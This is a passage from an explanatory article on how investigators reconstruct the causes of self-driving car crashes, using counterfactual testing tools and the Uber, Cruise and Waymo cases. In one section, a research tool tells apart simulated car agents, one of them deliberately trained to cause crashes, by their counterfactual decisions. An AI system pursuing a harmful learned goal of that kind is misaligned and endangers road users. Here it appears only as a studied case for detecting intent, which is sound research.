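| Speed: 10 to 20 km/h | 1.6 s | 2.0 s | Follow |
| Planner's threshold: 2.0 to 2.5 s | 2.2 s | 2.5 s | Follow |

The wrong class is a fault, but the car would have passed the cyclist even with the right class. With the right speed, it would have followed. The engineer can also work out that the decision changes from passing to following at a measured speed of 14 km/h, so the software could have measured the cyclist's speed as 5 km/h too low and still made the right choice.

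Raising the threshold also reverses the decision, but the threshold wasn't a mistake in the way the speed was. The designers chose it, and a higher one would keep the car from overtaking in many cases when it has enough room. The test shows what the decision depended on, but people still have to judge which of those things should have been different.

After each change, the engineer has to recompute everything that depends on the changed value. For example, both the forecast and the planner use the cyclist's speed. If the engineer corrects it from 10 to 20 km/h only in the planner, the planner will still use a forecast based on 10 km/h.

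### Questions for a logic solver

Someone who tries one value at a time may miss the one that matters. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool that can examine a whole range of values at once. It is designed for investigators who want to question a program much as a lawyer cross-examines a witness.

soid first runs the program with symbols in place of some numbers and collects the conditions under which the program takes each route. In the cyclist example, it could leave the cyclist's speed as v and find that the car passes if 4 − 20/(13.9 − v) is at least 2, with speeds in metres per second. A logic solver, which is software that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, then answers the investigator's question.

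An investigator might ask whether the car could have followed at some speed between 10 and 20 km/h. The answer is yes, and the solver gives an example, such as 17 km/h. If the investigator asks whether the car would have followed at every speed in that range, the answer is no, and the solver gives 12 km/h as a counterexample. When the answer to a question about every speed is yes, it holds for the whole range, which a handful of separate tests couldn't establish.

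Judson and colleagues tried soid on a simulated crash at a junction. A self-driving car without right of way pulled out in front of another car that was signalling a right turn but then drove straight on. The team had trained one version of the self-driving car with heavy penalties for crashing, one with rewards only for speed, and one with rewards for causing crashes. All three pulled out, so it was impossible to tell from this decision alone whether the cause was an honest misjudgement, recklessness or intent.

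The counterfactual questions did distinguish the versions. With a different turn signal, only the version that had learned to avoid crashes might have waited. When the other car's position could vary too, the version trained to crash would sometimes have waited, but the one trained only for speed never would. The question about the signal took about eight seconds to answer, and the one about position took two to five minutes because it covered a range of decimal numbers and created more possible paths through the program.

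soid analyses the whole program and not just the trained model in it. In a second test, a program that estimated health risks expected kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches. The model was sound, but the program reported a low risk where it should have reported a high one. soid took about four seconds to find a weight that would have changed the result. A car's software could contain the same kind of error if one component sent speeds in miles per hour and another read them as kilometres.

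soid has no model of how other road users react, so it computes only what the car would have decided. For judging a car's purpose, Judson and colleagues consider this more relevant than what would have happened next. The larger drawback is that the 2023 version works only with deterministic programs and doesn't support deep neural networks. An investigator could use it on a rule-based planner but not on Alpamayo.

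### Searching crash recordings for causes

An investigator using soid has to think of the right questions, but other tools search for causes automatically. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) does this for Apollo without rerunning the software. It checks the earlier part of a recording against the later part. For example, if Apollo predicted that a van would turn off and the recording shows that the van drove straight on, the prediction was wrong.

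The tool first removes the parts of the recording unrelated to the crash. For the moments that remain, it checks whether Apollo ignored the other road user, predicted the wrong path for them, made a bad decision such as overtaking at a junction, or planned an unsafe speed. If it finds none of these, it checks whether the car failed to follow its plan, for example because it skidded.

In one case, it cut a recording from 17 seconds to four. Apollo had overtaken one vehicle near a junction because it had mispredicted the path of another. By the time Apollo predicted that path correctly and decided to yield, it was travelling at 39 km/h and less than 14 metres away.

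Sun and colleagues' tool found causes in 103 of 110 simulated crashes. All the crashes happened in rain or snow, and the tool listed loss of control as a cause for all 103, which makes the result less impressive. In a better test, the team planted faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 crashes. The tool was right in 96% of the cases with prediction faults and 86% of those with planning faults. However, the planted faults were crude. One made Apollo treat every road user as unimportant, which is probably easier to spot than a slightly wrong forecast.

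A tool that only compares a recording with itself can't show whether the crash would have happened anyway. In the cyclist example, it might flag both the wrong class and the wrong speed, but it couldn't show that only the speed changed the decision.

*ROCAS* runs the software again in a simulator, rebuilding the crash from the recorded positions of the road users. It then changes the surroundings as little as possible until the crash disappears. It compares the messages from the runs with and without the crash to find the part of the software whose output diverged first. Finally, it restores the original surroundings and changes that part's settings until the crash disappears again. The software, Apollo, has 1,114 settings, and the comparison reduced the number to search by 86% on average. Without the comparison, the search found nothing in 12 hours.

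The team tested the tool on 144 collisions and emergency stops of 12 types, and it found a responsible setting for ten of the types. In one type, Apollo treated a car moving at 0.98 m/s as stationary because its threshold for movement was 0.99 m/s. As in the cyclist example, either of two changes prevented the crash, raising the other car's speed to 1.2 m/s or lowering the threshold to 0.5 m/s. In the other two types, the software lacked a function it needed, such as a way to avoid being hit from the side, so no setting could have helped.

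A setting that prevents a crash in such a test isn't necessarily a good repair. LAV, a research system that the team also tested, stopped in the road because it responded to the wrong traffic light. *ROCAS* prevented the stop by raising a braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. At 0.9, LAV would ignore its braking network unless the network gave at least a 90% probability that the car should brake, which could be disastrous at a real red light. The changed settings did better than the originals in 200 further tests, but those tests were slightly altered versions of the original drives. The team says the tool can help to adjust settings but not to fix them.

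Rebuilding a real incident in a simulator takes a lot of information that the log may not contain. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which is about self-driving heavy vehicles, therefore works from the incident recording alone. It looks for causes across several components, partly because a study of 221 faults in robot software found that failures often involved several components even when the fix changed only one file. Engineers can use this approach on incidents they can't rebuild, but its hypotheses remain untested until someone removes the suspected cause and reruns the software.

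### When removing a cause changes nothing

A counterfactual test can miss a cause if something else would have had the same effect. Suppose a parked lorry and a fallen branch both block the lane. If the engineer removes only one of them, the car still stops for the other. Someone who tested only one object at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids this by starting with an empty road and adding each object separately. The lorry alone then makes the car stop, and so does the branch. But this method can miss causes that only work together. With just the cyclist on the road, the car passes, and with just the van, it drives straight on. The car follows the cyclist only when the van is there too.

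Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, recommend two searches. To reproduce a crash, engineers look for a smallest set of objects that causes it on an otherwise empty road. To prevent the crash, they look for a smallest set of objects whose removal from the full scene stops it from happening. In one example, a simulated car hit an obstacle on a crowded track. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to cause the crash, and so were 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore didn't prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together did.

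The team's search excludes the obstacle that the car hit, since removing it would prevent the crash but explain nothing. (No investigator would report that the collision with the cyclist happened because there was a cyclist.)

The number of possible sets of obstacles to remove doubles with each obstacle, reaching 524,288 for a scene with 19. Yaacov and colleagues first try random removals and note which ones prevent the crash. They then rank each obstacle by the size of the smallest crash-preventing set that included it, with the smallest first, and search in that order. Depending on the track, this took 110 to 2,305 simulations for 19 obstacles, compared with 286 to 3,169 for a search that tried the smallest sets first. Running that many simulations is feasible in a fast simulator with stationary obstacles, but much harder with road users who react to the car and to one another.

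### Impossible scenes and unexplained networks

Some changes produce a scene that could never occur. Suppose the engineer raises the cyclist's logged speed to 20 km/h but leaves the earlier positions 28 cm apart at intervals of a tenth of a second, which corresponds to 10 km/h. A planner with written rules will still apply those rules, but a neural network trained on real drives has never received such contradictory data, so its response may reveal little about how it responds to real cyclists. Similarly, if the engineer erases the cyclist from a camera image and leaves a smudge, the network may respond to the smudge.

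Judson and colleagues let the investigator alter the scene freely. They considered allowing only scenes similar to the real one, but thought similarity would be extremely difficult to measure, so they rely on the investigator's judgement.

Engineers can remove an object completely from a simulated scene. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes one object at a time in the CARLA simulator and measures each object's importance by the resulting change in the car's driving. PlanT 2.0, a neural planner that receives a list of objects instead of images, drives the car. The paper challenges the common shortcut of judging an object's importance by attention, the weights that a network assigns to different parts of its input.

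Even a well-designed test may identify the input that caused a decision without explaining why it did. In another case in *ROCAS*, LAV braked in the middle of a roundabout with a red truck ahead. Its braking network normally gave a value near zero when there was no red light, but here it gave about 0.2, above the threshold of 0.1. When the truck was removed, the car drove through. *ROCAS* suggests that the truck looked partly like a red traffic light. This is plausible, but removing the whole truck can't show which of its features mattered.

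An engineer could paint the simulated truck blue and try again. If the car drove on, the colour must have mattered. Further tests could narrow the cause to a particular patch of red at a particular height, but they wouldn't show how the network had come to associate that patch with braking. With an end-to-end model, *ROCAS* can find the object that triggered the crash but can't trace the fault any further, because the model has no separate stages or settings to search.

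Engineers may be able to fix a fault without fully understanding its cause. They can add red trucks to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the test. A counterfactual test could also have helped with Motional's car, whose planner chose paths into a cyclist. If engineers had removed the cyclist from the planner's input, the chosen path would probably have stayed the same. They would then have known, even without understanding the network, that the cyclist wasn't affecting the planner's choice. If they had tested only the whole car, they would have seen it brake with the cyclist present and not brake with the cyclist removed, and concluded that everything was working.

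## What crash investigations have been able to reconstruct

Researchers have tested their replay tools mostly on simulated crashes, but three real American cases have detailed public accounts. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In 2025 and 2026 Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes.

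### Tempe: five seconds of changing labels

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber gave the NTSB data from the whole trip and a playback of what the sensors had picked up. Recorders installed by Volvo, which built the car, agreed with Uber's data about how the car had moved. Investigators had only Uber's data for the detected objects and the forecasts.

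Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other". It forecast an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. For example, it normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

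| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Forecast | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | None |
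| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Too late to steer, one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Pause ends, alarm sounds, car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

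(The car began to slow before the pause because it was due to turn right at the next junction.)

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no tracking history. If the classification then stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along a lane, as a vehicle or a bicycle would. It might have predicted that she would walk across the road if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB adds that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

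Uber had also limited how the software could brake. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms. If the car could still avoid a collision within the limits after that second, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

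The recorded speeds allow an estimate of how much each of these faults mattered. Within Uber's limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. At 2.6 seconds before the crash, it was about 50 metres from the point of impact, so a correct forecast then would have left it room to stop. At 1.2 seconds before the crash, it had 22 metres left. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 metres. Even if the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to respond, the car would have slowed to about 14 mph before hitting Herzberg.

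Volvo also simulated the crash with its own emergency braking turned on. The car came with this system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Across 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, the system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, so the real result might have been worse.

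According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash or make it less severe. The car's operator looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been looking at the tablet that connected her to the software. The tablet's data showed that she hadn't used it for 19 minutes, and a camera showed her looking towards the place where she had put her phone. The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement but not how the software repeatedly changed its classification of the object ahead, though she didn't need that information to see a person on the road. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

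The timeline records that the classifier labeled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle at one moment and as an unknown object at the next, but not why. A small communication delay also left it unclear whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before the operator took over. Uber fixed the fault that investigators could explain by changing its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

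### San Francisco: a run-over classified as a side impact

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then drove on with her underneath, but she survived.

Cruise and General Motors commissioned an outside investigation, in which the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's findings with those of a law firm into a single timeline. The Cruise car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. At 4.8 seconds before it hit her, its forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between the two, but the software didn't account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her about two seconds later, and the Cruise car soon lost track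 of her, recognising her only now and then.

The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. If the car had started braking at once, it would have avoided her. Having detected something in the road, it sent the command to brake half a second after she entered the lane. It hit her at 18.6 mph.

The software then classified the collision as a side impact. It relied on the objects it had been tracking just before the impact, but the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of the woman. Carrier Management (2024), a trade publication for insurers, lists three software errors that Exponent reported: the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own position were all wrong. As a result, the car tried to pull over out of traffic instead of staying where it was. It started moving again 0.05 seconds after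 it had stopped.

The car dragged the woman about six metres at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them. The car stopped only because one of its wheels was slipping, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have continued for 30 metres.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car, which had paused for only a twentieth of a second, should have needed their permission to move again.

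The law firm concluded that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan, which Koopman calls "narrowly true". The Cruise car had more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted she would be out of the way in time. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. Both accounts pass a counterfactual test, since either a more careful Nissan driver or earlier braking by the Cruise car would have prevented the second impact.

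Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a defect that, in the company's description quoted by NHTSA, concerns what the car did after a collision. The recall therefore covered the pull-over but not the late braking or the lost tracking.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, which means the parts worked as designed and the design was inadequate. Outsiders can't learn much more about why the tracking failed. The published version omits even the direction the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2024) calls the technical analysis heavily redacted and notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The analysis may still be right, but outsiders can't check it against the data.

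### What Cruise showed and what it left out

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what staff then told officials. Staff planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and let the "video speak for itself". They didn't mention the dragging in their initial meetings with regulators. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Journalists saw a version that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

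Cruise accurately described the Nissan's role, but the public account omitted that the Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel attributes this omission to a fixation on correcting early news stories, which had blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

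More recording wouldn't have prevented these problems, because the car had stored what officials needed and NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours of its meeting with Cruise. Remote staff had also seen the car drag the pedestrian almost as it happened, but Cruise's crisis team had to discover this for itself early the next morning.

Quinn Emanuel had more trouble reconstructing the meetings than Exponent had with the crash. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. A forensic search of Cruise's systems still couldn't establish which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. (The car's movements are known to a hundredth of a second.)

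### A school bus fault traced to one release

American manufacturers that find a safety defect must file a recall report with NHTSA, even if the repair is an over-the-air software update. Waymo left the form's "Description of the cause" field blank in its filings on school buses and on freeway construction zones, and put its explanations under the description of the defect.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives an unusually exact explanation of why Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It did not cause this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights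 flashing or its stop arm out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

Engineers identified this cause in October by analysing the cars' behaviour, after a count of incidents showed that the cars were passing school buses more often. The filing doesn't explain why the new prediction method wrongly indicated that a car was blocking a bus when the bus wasn't trying to move.

The remedy changes what the car does after it makes a prediction, so updated cars no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying put for a school bus. The filing doesn't mention any correction to the predictions themselves. Either repair would stop this behaviour, but a car that still makes the wrong prediction could make a different mistake because of it.

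In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for more than the recall form requires. It requested video of each incident, synchronised with pictures of the car's planned paths and its forecasts for other road users, and a brief explanation of each decision. Wherever the video didn't make the car's behaviour clear, NHTSA also asked for further views of the software's perception and planning. Someone would need these records to reconstruct a decision, although Waymo prepares the pictures and explanations itself.

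Waymo finished updating its cars' software on 17 November 2025, but some kept passing school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January, when an empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The update couldn't have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer. The preliminary report doesn't cover what the agent could see or why they made the mistake.

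In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under examination happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Given the January case, the later incidents probably have more than one cause. If so, Waymo may have correctly explained and repaired the fault behind the first incidents without solving the wider problem.

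### Closed lanes and an "and/or"

Waymo was much vaguer about freeway construction zones. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 events: six cars drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo says they did so because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

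These are different faults. If a car recognises the cones but drives between them to avoid a lorry, its planner has prioritised the two dangers wrongly. If it doesn't recognise the closure, its perception or its map has failed. The "and/or" covers either fault or any mixture of the two, and the filing doesn't say what the other hazards were. The remedy addresses both faults. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, changed their priority relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down if they might be in one. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June.

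Incidents continued after the June update. AutoSpies reports that Waymo's next filing lists eight in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to the paraphrase in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo attributes the new recall to "unusual circumstances". The June update may have failed, or the autumn incidents may have had other causes. The account of the first 13 incidents never established their cause, so nobody can tell from it which explanation is right.

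Waymo filed that recall on 19 November 2026, together with another about police officers who direct traffic by hand. Each covers 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the recall for closed lanes still had no software fix at the end of the month. Waymo had stopped driving on freeways in the meantime. NHTSA accepts recall reports without a remedy but requires the company to describe one later in an amended report. NHTSA did so earlier in 2026, when it acknowledged a Waymo recall over flooded roads.

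The other recall does have a fix, which reached the last cars on 6 November. The recall followed a crash in May. An officer had waved a Waymo to a stop, but passing traffic then hid the officer from the car. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit another vehicle. This account makes the car's behaviour clear, but not whether the software discarded the officer's instruction or decided that it no longer applied.

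Someone in the car could see that things were going wrong. A passenger quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* said his car sped up among construction signs, with police lights in the distance. Seven cars made a similar mistake near San Francisco on the same day, so remote staff who understood the first event quickly might have kept others off that stretch. Waymo's filing gives no times, so it isn't clear how many of the seven this would have helped. The June remedy gave remote staff more ways to assist a car in a construction zone.

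### How far back each account goes

| | Earliest software fault named | Left open | Who could check the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Frequent changes of class, each of which erased earlier positions | Why the class kept changing | NTSB |
| Cruise | No allowance for a collision between the Nissan and the woman, then lost tracking | Why the tracking failed | Exponent, for the companies |
| Waymo, school buses | A new method of predicting other road users' intentions | Why it made cars think they were blocking the bus | Waymo, and NHTSA as far as Waymo supplies data |
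| Waymo, construction zones | Wrong priorities "and/or" failed recognition | Which of these happened in which event | Waymo |

These accounts explain what the rest of the software did with a network's output, but none explains why the network produced it. Knowing what the software did was often enough to choose a repair. For example, Uber could stop the software from discarding Herzberg's earlier positions without knowing why it had classified her as a vehicle.

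In three of the incidents, a car failed to act on something it had detected shortly before. Uber's car discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, Cruise's lost track of a woman another car had just hit, and Waymo's started moving when it could no longer detect the officer. Engineers at other companies can test their own software for the same weakness.

### Whether staged software helped

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe timeline because the software worked in stages. The timeline consists of the software's classifications, forecasts and plans, so an investigator can see which one was wrong at each step. If a single network had turned the camera images into a path, investigators would have had to rerun it with altered images to find out, for instance, whether the bicycle had caused the error.

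That argument is hypothetical, because none of these cases involved a purely end-to-end model. Uber and Cruise used separate stages with learned parts, and Waymo trains its software as a whole but keeps explicit representations of objects. The Benavides case against Tesla concerned a driver-assistance system. No investigation with access like the NTSB's in Tempe has examined an end-to-end driverless car, so nobody can yet compare the two designs on real crashes.

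The two Waymo recalls are also a reason not to give the design too much credit. Both concern the company's fifth-generation software, but the school bus filing names a release and a mechanism, while the construction-zone filing describes the cause with "and/or". This is probably because the school bus fault arrived with a particular update, so engineers could compare the software before and after it. The construction-zone recall covers software going back to March 2022. A company could also compare releases of an end-to-end model to find which update caused a fault, but it might not be able to tell which part of the model's reasoning had changed.

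Access to the data differed as much as the software did. The NTSB had Uber's full records and published what it found, the public got a redacted version of Exponent's work, and Waymo has so far summarised its own incidents. With so few cases, it's impossible to separate the effect of the software's design from the effect of access to the data. The open federal investigations of Waymo could help. If NHTSA publishes the planned paths and forecasts it has asked for, outsiders can check whether they support Waymo's explanation of the school bus incidents.
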